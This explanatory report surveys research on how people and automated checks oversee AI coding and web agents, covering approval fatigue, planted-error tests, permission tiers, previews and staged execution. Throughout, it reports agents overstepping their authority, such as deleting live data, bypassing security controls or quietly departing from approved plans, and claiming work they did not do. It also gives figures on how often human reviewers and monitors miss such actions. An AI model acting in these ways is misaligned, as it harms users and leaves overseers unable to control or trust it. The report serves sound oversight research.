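Automation complacency means checking a system less closely because it has usually been right. After an agent has made 2,000 correct calls, an employee with other work to do may reasonably infer that the next one is probably correct too, even though a good record on routine actions is weak evidence about a deletion the agent has never attempted. Mitchell and colleagues list complacency beside automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Both differ from fatigue, because even a well-rested supervisor can trust an agent too much.

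Reviewers also lose skill, though this takes longer. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when they most need to step in. An employee who used to delete accounts by hand would know that the job normally removes about 3,000. After two years of leaving it to an agent, they may not realize that 9,400 is too many.

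Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that discourage scrutiny.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence for skill loss is mostly indirect. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show they had become worse at catching errors. Much of the other evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, so it supports the claim that delegation erodes skill better than the claim that supervision does. A developer who supervises an agent in the morning and writes code in the afternoon might lose very little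 skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. This is a fair reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it does not rule it out. They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that users rarely study each detail and that explanations can be wrong.

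### From search displays to tool calls

A person looking for a T knows what a T looks like, but a wrong argument has no distinctive appearance. The date in call 187 looks like any other date until the employee works out what it should be. If they check only that the call contains a plausible date, they will be equally suspicious of wrong and correct calls, however alert they are. Their sensitivity is then zero, and their hit rate equals their false alarm rate, as in plan approval.

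Studies suggest that people overseeing agents often miss important errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at detecting defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

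Other differences favour the supervisor. Laboratory vigilance tasks are often boring and undemanding, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far their results extend to settings such as offices. Tool calls vary more than Ts and Ls, and some contain words that show they are important. An employee who sees the word "delete" can slow down and apply a lower criterion to that call alone. Employees may also care more about their own customers than paid participants care about finding a letter.

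Network security analysts are a closer comparison to approvers than people searching for letters, because they too must understand what they read. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how these analysts read streams of alerts, most of them false positives, and have to investigate each one to find the real threats. Their job shows that rare threats and demanding reading occur together outside the laboratory, but it does not give a miss rate for tool calls, and the 30% from the baggage experiment should not be used as one.

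### What restores detection

Expertise seems to offer little protection against the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers) in how far rarity shifted the criterion. Expertise could still matter a great deal for tool calls, because it can raise sensitivity. Someone who knows the customer database can recognise 9,400 as too many, but a newcomer can't, however carefully they read.

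There is good evidence that breaks reduce the vigilance decrement, but they don't change how often the agent's calls are wrong. An employee returning from a break still knows that the next call is very unlikely to be wrong. Forcing people to wait before they answer has also failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, so an "approve" button that stays grey for five seconds may add only delay.

People tend to miss the same targets, so adding a second approver helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If two people each caught 80% of errors independently, together they would catch 96%. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which a second searcher usually missed what the first had missed, although other studies have found some benefit.

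The most promising remedy is to plant errors among the calls a person reviews. Many countries already require a version of this at airports, where software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students searching for letters. In an experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

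However, the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, participants searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Planting wrong dates among an agent's calls might therefore not help a reviewer notice when a call uses the wrong database. A company can plant only the errors it has thought of, and the agent may make others.

Chen and Howe had less success with planted targets. Using students and simplified images, they compared one reader who saw many planted targets with the Australian practice of having two readers for each mammogram. In the experiment with more realistic tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve sensitivity, so they advised against a clinical trial. Because they compared planting with double reading, and each condition had only 13 or 14 initial readers, the result does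 not show that planting is useless for a single reader. Planting may also help a supervisor by making them more willing to report a target, if a miss does far more harm than a needless stop.

For the deletion job, raising the share of wrong calls from one in 240 to one in ten would take about 26 planted errors per run. The harness would have to stop each one from running even if the supervisor approved it. The planted errors would add a lot of reading, but they would let the company estimate how often the supervisor catches a wrong call, which it can't do from one real error per run. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed test items to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance.

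Another of their proposals aims to improve understanding by having the person record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. In the deletion job, the employee would write down roughly how many accounts they expected to lose. An employee who had just written "about 3,000" would have a reason to stop on seeing 9,400, even on the 187th call. The method takes effort, though, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

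## Studies of people approving and checking agents' work

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and said that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. But the rate alone doesn't show how carefully users checked the prompts, because it also depends on how many deserved a refusal.

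Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are wrong. A careful user refuses all ten, along with 60 correct requests, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach, and so approves 93%. Another user who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but on average catches fewer than one of the ten errors.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer, higher approval rate of 97% for permission prompts. It announced that an automated check would replace these prompts by default on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests.

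Users are therefore quite willing to say no to an agent. Rejecting a plan may just be how they ask for a better one, so the 39% doesn't mean that they found errors in two plans out of five. But the pattern is a problem for catching wrong tool-call arguments, because users push back most on plans, which often leave the arguments out, and least on individual calls, which contain them.

Approval rates, including the 97%, also leave out every call that runs without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

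### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic also published data in February 2026 on how Claude Code users' behavior changes with experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of Anthropic's text.

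People who approve more also interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation, which appears in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is that experienced users tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening only when needed.

The data fit that account, but interruptions could also rise without users watching more closely. A user who approves each call can redirect the agent by refusing one. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way left to stop it. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product.

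A count of interruptions also can't establish that users step in "when needed", because it leaves out the times they should have stepped in and didn't. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command by showing one to each of 1,053 paid testers. A research company recruited the testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

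The testers refused 143 of the commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is the most direct evidence so far on how people supervising an agent approve its actions. Unlike an employee reading a plan, the testers had the dangerous text on the screen and an agent waiting for their answer, but most approved the command. The drop after 50 prompts is what approval fatigue would produce, though Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

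Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers, so the result is limited evidence of their judgment. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission requests in general, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with 2.49 for the supervisor in the earlier calculations. If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands, the same share as of harmful ones, their sensitivity would be zero. The missing rate also makes the decline hard to interpret, because testers would have missed more harmful commands whether they grew reluctant to refuse or stopped reading.

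It isn't clear whether people do better or worse in their own work than the testers did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. But they had no code of their own at risk, and a sensible person might approve a command in a test environment that they would refuse on a company server. The planted command was easier to recognise than the wrong date in call 187. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with its automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

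Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. Users were not assigned to a mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The figures also don't measure how often such harm occurs in unflagged sessions.

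People did much better in an informal online game about approving agents' commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports that players missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. Players of such a game presumably expect threats and have no other work to finish, so it is weak evidence about everyday approval. But it suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when that is their only task.

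Some of the game's prompts were impossible to judge. One was a request to read `.zshrc`, a file of command-line settings. Reading it is harmless for some developers, but others keep passwords for online services there. The prompt shows the exact argument but not the file's contents, so action approval can also fail for lack of information.

### Checking finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* studied how people review an agent's work after it has finished. The 36 participants all had at least basic Python skills, and each completed six short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function. The participant could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code once it passed a set of automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

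In two of the six tasks the code was correct, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail. The other two had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

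Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The researchers separately measured how well participants thought they had checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect. Confidence was a poor predictor of success. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, participants' average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not.

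Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since someone who always gives themselves a 5 isn't necessarily more careful than someone who always gives a 3. People who fixed only one of the two silent defects usually said they had been more thorough on that one.

Nearly everyone did some checking. The table shows how far they got.

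| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people ran a check that wasn't specific to the task. They reran an old example, or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. A company that recorded only whether its reviewers had run an extra check would have scored them at 92%. In five cases, a participant had the evidence on the screen and did not realise what it meant.

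Other signs of effort were hard to interpret. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but they may have spent some of the extra time repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so a company could not rely on them to detect an inattentive supervisor.

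After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may account for part of the improvement. Participants' confidence predicted success no better than before.

An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a company that plants errors among an agent's calls may need to do so often, because each one would make the supervisor more attentive for only a short time.

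### A display that made people more confident

A better display might also help reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked on this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks users to approve a plan and any irreversible actions.

In the first study, participants supervised live runs of three tasks at once. The tasks were to add a pizza to an online order, collect tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants and agents together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation wrong in ten of twelve.

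In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it. This happened in six runs, and only three of the six participants noticed. Asking for approval before irreversible actions would not catch this error, because putting a guessed price into a sum is easily undone. In the pizza task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

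The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart was also a problem, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. As with plan approval, seeing a sensible method reassured them about details they had not checked.

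The third study compared Magentic-UI's usual record of steps with a new display that added the requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and the assumptions the agent had made. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Participants were right 72.9% of the time with the usual display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. They rejected two correct answers with the usual display and none with the new one, which accounts for the difference.

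When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer changed more, from 3.6 out of 7 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one.

How the researchers built the display may explain part of this. They wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. In the deletion job, such a display could put a tick next to "inactive for two years" while the call contained the wrong date. The list of assumptions is more promising because it can reveal a choice the user never made. Participants liked it, and several wanted to change assumptions they disagreed with. It would help with call 187 only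 if it included the cutoff date and the employee checked that date.

### Hit rates and how often errors occurred

The next table puts the three measured hit rates beside the frequency of errors in each study.

| Study | When people checked | Frequency of errors | Share caught or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of permission prompts | Before a command ran | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
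| *Looks Fine to Me* | After the agent finished a task | A silent defect in one task in three | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | After the run | Half of the answers | 54% |

People caught more errors where errors were more common, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But the studies differ in almost everything else. The reviewers had minutes to examine each piece of work, whereas someone approving a command may give it a second or two. The kinds of errors also differed.

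None of the studies measures how often people catch an error like the one in call 187, a plausible wrong value in one of several hundred calls. Anthropic's test is the closest, because it put a single bad command among routine prompts during a run. After 50 or more prompts, testers caught the command 5% of the time, which is a reason to worry about call 187. But the command was conspicuous, and the testers' own files were not at stake.

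### Failures people expect to notice

Studies with planted errors test how people handle failures that the researchers thought of. For a broader view, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They found 6,623 accounts of an agent departing from what its user expected, and sorted them into 23 types. In the most common type, an agent kept running without making progress. In 11.5% of the accounts, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. One user complained that after they approve the plan, the agent "quietly does something else."

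These shares don't show how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys them and can't post about what they never noticed. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios of five types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice.

Users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). They thought they might miss serious failures such as an agent bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, or reporting work it had not done. They expected to spot failures of manner more easily, such as flattery, which are visible in the agent's replies.

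These ratings are expectations. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type, and nobody tested whether they would have caught an example of it. There is also no separate type for a wrong argument in a tool call. The cutoff date in call 187 is closest to the type in which an agent violates an explicit instruction, but that type includes departures that look deliberate as well as slips.

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did participants who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for. People may also count a failure as experienced only if they noticed it, so those who missed it would end up in the other group.

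People's memories of agents' failures are also unreliable. The researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down before showing them any scenarios, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of this kind of failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it. A manager who asks supervisors what has gone wrong lately may therefore hear about only a few of the problems they noticed and none of the problems they missed.

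### What organisations need to provide

The share of an agent's mistakes that a supervisor catches depends partly on conditions that only an employer or a software company can change. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that oversight is effective only if the supervisor knows what the agent can and can't do, can observe its work, has control over its behaviour, and can intervene in time. They say that the companies building agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, but pay less attention to helping supervisors understand the agent's abilities and observe its work. Adding a prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

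Their main example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on the kind of work it does. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic test. The team found the error only by reviewing how the agent had reached the answer.

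Finding it took time, and it took people who knew how the analysis should be done. Passi and Singh say organisations should provide both, and treat oversight as part of a person's job instead of an informal addition to a full workload. They also want organisations to settle in advance who can:

- halt the agent or withdraw its credentials
- inspect its records and order a rerun
- challenge a result before anyone relies on it

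The organisation as a whole should also adopt the product only if it gets access to the agent's logs and the right to an independent assessment. It should decide beforehand what counts as an incident and how people should report one. Individual users need clear controls, and teams need a way to review work and escalate concerns. Passi and Singh warn that without such arrangements the supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

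In the deletion job, the employee would need enough time to examine the call, some idea of how many accounts should be deleted, and permission to delay the work over a doubt that might turn out to be wrong. An employer that measures only how quickly the job finishes gives the employee a reason to approve the call.

The report is based on fieldwork in one laboratory and on interviews, and does not test whether these conditions raise the hit rate. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three sources are not fully independent. The results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that access and authority are not enough by themselves. Its participants could read all the code, run it, change it and decide when to hand it over, but left 43 of the 71 silent defects unfixed.

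## Checking at decision boundaries

If a supervisor can pay close attention to only a few of an agent's 240 calls, someone has to choose which ones. Zhu and Cai suggest decision boundaries as one of the best places. A call is at a decision boundary if at least one of these is true:

- Nobody can undo it.
- It goes beyond what the person authorised.
- It depends on a preference that only the person knows.

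Each condition can hold without the others, as these invented variations on the account-deletion job show.

| Call | Can someone undo it? | Did the employee authorise it? | Does it depend on an unstated preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete an account that the employee named | No | Yes | No |
| Suspend an account when the task was only to count inactive ones | Yes | No | No |
| Choose a formal or friendly tone for a draft notice to customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
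| Count the inactive accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, the employee has already made the decision, but a stop is still useful because a wrong account number would do permanent damage. In the second, the damage is easy to repair, but the agent had no authority to suspend anyone. The third call is harmless and authorised, but the agent can only guess which tone the employee would like. The last call is routine.

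Call 187 meets two of the conditions. The deletion is permanent, and it covers 6,300 accounts that the employee never agreed to delete. The call does not depend on an unstated preference, because the employee said "two years".

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a longer list of reasons to interrupt an agent. Besides irreversible actions and doubt about what the user meant, it includes high cost, effects on other people and actions the agent has not taken before in that setting. High cost and effects on others are often signs that the agent needs more authority than it has. Novelty is closer to an anomaly, since a new action may be reversible, authorised and what the person wants.

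### Why the tool's name is not enough

Stopping the agent whenever it uses a tool on a list of dangerous ones is a simple but imperfect way to find boundaries, because the risk also depends on how the agent uses the tool. An agent can use the same email tool to send a reminder to the employee or a false notice to 9,400 customers. It can also exceed its authority with a tool that only reads files, by opening a colleague's medical records.

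*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automated checks on this problem. It places each of its 50 scenarios in four authorisation contexts, so a check based only on the operation would return the same result in all four.

Rules that also examine the arguments do better, but they still miss a lot. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with its built-in permission controls. The controls can match a command, a file path or a web domain. They can't express "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains, or a rule that one part of a system may read certain data but never write it. By a model's estimate, the controls covered 16.6% of the written rules, and a human-labelled sample suggested the true share was lower.

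### Three hard cases

The request to "clean up old branches", from Anthropic's incident log, is hard because the user did not say whether "old" meant unused for a month or already merged into the main project, or whether the agent could touch the shared server. Anthropic would block the agent's deletion partly because the request was vague and partly because the action was destructive and irreversible. The same command could have been fully authorised if the user had asked the agent to delete every remote branch merged before June. Whether the deletion is irreversible also depends on facts outside the command, since a colleague may still have a copy of the branch.

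Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a hotel room for under €200, and the agent finds a non-refundable room for €170 and a refundable one for €190. A spending limit would allow the cheaper room, but the agent couldn't get the money back after paying. Whether the option to cancel is worth €20 depends on how firm the employee's travel plans are. If the employee had written "the cheapest room, my dates are fixed", the agent would know which room to book. Stopping before payment would then only help catch a mistake, such as booking the wrong night.

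In the third case, an agent deletes 30 nightly backups, one call at a time, to free disk space. The last call looks just like the first 29, but it leaves the company with no way to restore its database. To find this boundary, a check has to count the remaining backups. Losing the backups also makes some later actions permanent, such as deleting a customer account, which could have been undone that morning.

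### Magentic-UI's action guards

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort tool calls. The software blocks actions on a forbidden list, runs those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too coarse, the software stops safe actions, but very fine categories take a lot of work to maintain.

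Magentic-UI's action guards also check mainly for irreversible or harmful actions, combining the developers' labels with a language model's judgment. The agent asks about the user's preferences separately, through clarifying questions.

In a study with 12 users, Mozannar and colleagues found that people wanted approval prompts for some actions much more than for others. Six participants thought the agent did not need permission to add an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted it to ask before making a payment. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. But two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

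Five participants also wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was vague. One said that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan. This suggests that the system asked too often about reversible actions and too rarely about preferences. Four participants wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. That would help in the deletion job, where the employee wants the agent to change the date and continue.

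Mozannar and colleagues also ran 24 adversarial scenarios, and none succeeded against the default configuration. That configuration had other protections, including an isolated browser with no saved logins, so the result is weak evidence of how often the guard itself misjudges an action. The comments from 12 people don't provide an error rate either.

Someone also has to decide where the boundaries are on each website. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues that a site's maintainers should help set them, because a bank needs different approval steps from a news article. A bank knows which transfers it can recall, but a shop may have little reason to interrupt a customer who is about to make a non-refundable purchase.

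### Anthropic's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers.

| Tier | Calls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that can't change anything, and calls the user has chosen to always allow | Run without a check |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Run without a check, because version control lets the user review the changes |
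| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere | A second model allows or blocks the call |

The first two tiers mostly let through calls that change nothing or that the user can review and reverse. In the third tier, the checking model applies more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion and changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. It then checks for evidence that the user authorised the action.

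In the first stage of the check, the model gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. In the second, it reasons through the calls it flagged. When Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the deletion job would have about one needless block in 240 calls.

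Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do something beyond its instructions. The full system let through 17% of them, or about nine, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. Adding the second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They were not random, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the check might do better or worse on those. It is small because such cases arise only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone records it. Anthropic's larger test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside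 the company, and the system missed 5.7% of them, but they cover only one type of harm.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the mistakes described earlier, about consent rather than danger. Some came from vague instructions, and others happened because the user had approved a similar action before and the model took that as permission for the new one. This pattern makes sense because a model can learn from its training which commands are dangerous, but not what a particular user meant to allow. Anthropic tried rewriting the model's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

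When the system blocks a call, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer approach. In an interactive session, the system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If the system blocked call 187, the agent might delete fewer accounts or skip the step, and the employee might not find out until the end. This would interrupt the employee less, but nobody would ask them which accounts to delete.

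Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off every check, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed each action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default on every subscription plan.

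### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could also learn a person's preferences from their past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for decisions about whether an agent may share personal data with a tool. They recruited 205 people online and asked each to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about whether it could share data such as their address or bank details. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time.

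The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's answers from their other answers, their background and the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than the 69% it would have scored by always predicting "share". Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because always predicting "share" would have overridden every refusal. The full model wrongly predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

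Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the predictions in which the model was most confident, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests, so a person would still have to decide the rest. The model was least accurate on sensitive data. It was right about payment details 59.1% of the time, and most of its errors were refusals of requests that people would have allowed. People also disagreed with one another about such data, so other people's answers were less helpful.

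The test covered only "always" and "never" answers, 7,563 of them from 181 people. It left out every case in which someone wanted the assistant to ask again, even though 47.1% of answers were "yes, but ask me next time" when a tool needed a piece of data and the participant agreed it was needed. The 85.1% therefore shows how well the model predicts settled preferences, but not whether it can recognise when a person wants to be asked.

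A system that learns from people's decisions also learns their mistakes. A well-timed prompt doesn't correct a mistaken belief about what the agent needs. Participants agreed to share data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a tool needed it, compared with about 38% when they recognised that the tool didn't need it.

Before the agent starts, a program can also try to work out which permissions the task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models on this. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, given only a few examples, did so in 11%, but it left more risk from unnecessary permissions. Narrower permissions make it easier to notice when the agent exceeds them, but they also interrupt ordinary work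 more often.

### Showing the effect of a call

If the software finds the boundary in the deletion job and stops the agent at call 187, the employee no longer has to pick out the deletion from among 239 other calls and is more likely to read it carefully. But the employee already knew that the agent was going to delete accounts, so the stop doesn't reveal that the date is wrong.

Whether the employee notices a mistake depends on what the prompt shows. The table compares three versions of the prompt in two cases, the wrong cutoff date and the earlier variation in which the agent measures inactivity by purchases instead of logins.

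| What the prompt shows | Wrong date | Purchases instead of logins |
|---|---|---|
| The raw call | A cutoff of 2025-12-04, which the employee has to compare with today's date | The correct date, beside a field named `last_purchase` |
| The number of accounts it would delete | 9,400 | 4,600 |
| The most recent login among those accounts | 3 December 2025, only a year ago | This morning |

To check the raw call or the number of accounts, the employee has to know or work out the right value. The most recent login is more useful because the employee can compare it directly with their request, which was to delete accounts that nobody had used for two years. At least one of the accounts selected for deletion has been used much more recently.

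A good preview therefore depends on the task. For an email, it might show the number of recipients and how many are outside the company. For a payment, it might show the recipient's name and whether the payment can be refunded. Someone has to choose these details in advance, and a preview designed to expose one error may hide another. For example, the most recent login would look normal if the agent chose the right accounts in the wrong region.

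The preview should come from the database, because an agent that misunderstood the request could also misdescribe its own call. In this case, the software could run the same search without deleting anything. It should then delete only the accounts on the resulting list, because the search could return different accounts a few minutes later. Some effects are harder to preview. A program can count an email's recipients, but it can't show how they will react.

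### Undo and staged execution

Making an action reversible can postpone a decision boundary. The agent could suspend the accounts for 30 days before deleting them, which would give customers time to complain. Similarly, Claude Code's second tier lets the agent edit project files without a check because the edits can be undone.

Undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a customer logs in twice a year, 30 days may be too short. Restoring an account also doesn't reverse every effect of the suspension, such as an order the customer couldn't place. The other two conditions still apply even when an action can be undone. For example, an agent asked only to count the inactive accounts has no authority to suspend them.

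Staged execution limits the damage by having the agent do a small part of the job first. The agent could suspend 50 accounts chosen at random from its list of 9,400. About two thirds of the accounts on the list don't belong there, so an employee who looked up the last login for five of the 50 would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. With the purchase error, where about a third of the accounts are wrong, the chance would be 86%. The employee doesn't need to know how many accounts to expect, but does have to look at the five records. The method is much weaker when errors are rare. If only 1% of the accounts were wrong, the employee would find a mistake about 5% of the time.

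An agent can email ten customers before the other 9,390, but some jobs, such as a single bank transfer, can't be split into stages. Zhu and Cai argue that organisations should let an agent do more only where there is evidence that they can detect failures and recover from them safely. By that standard, a company should try restoring a few suspended accounts before it lets the agent suspend thousands.

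### A test with AI supervisors

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested what supervisors can achieve when they see each irreversible action before it runs. The supervisors were five AI models, and no people took part. Each model watched 87 recorded runs of an agent handling refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Of these runs, 62 were going to fail and 25 to succeed, but the supervisors did not know which.

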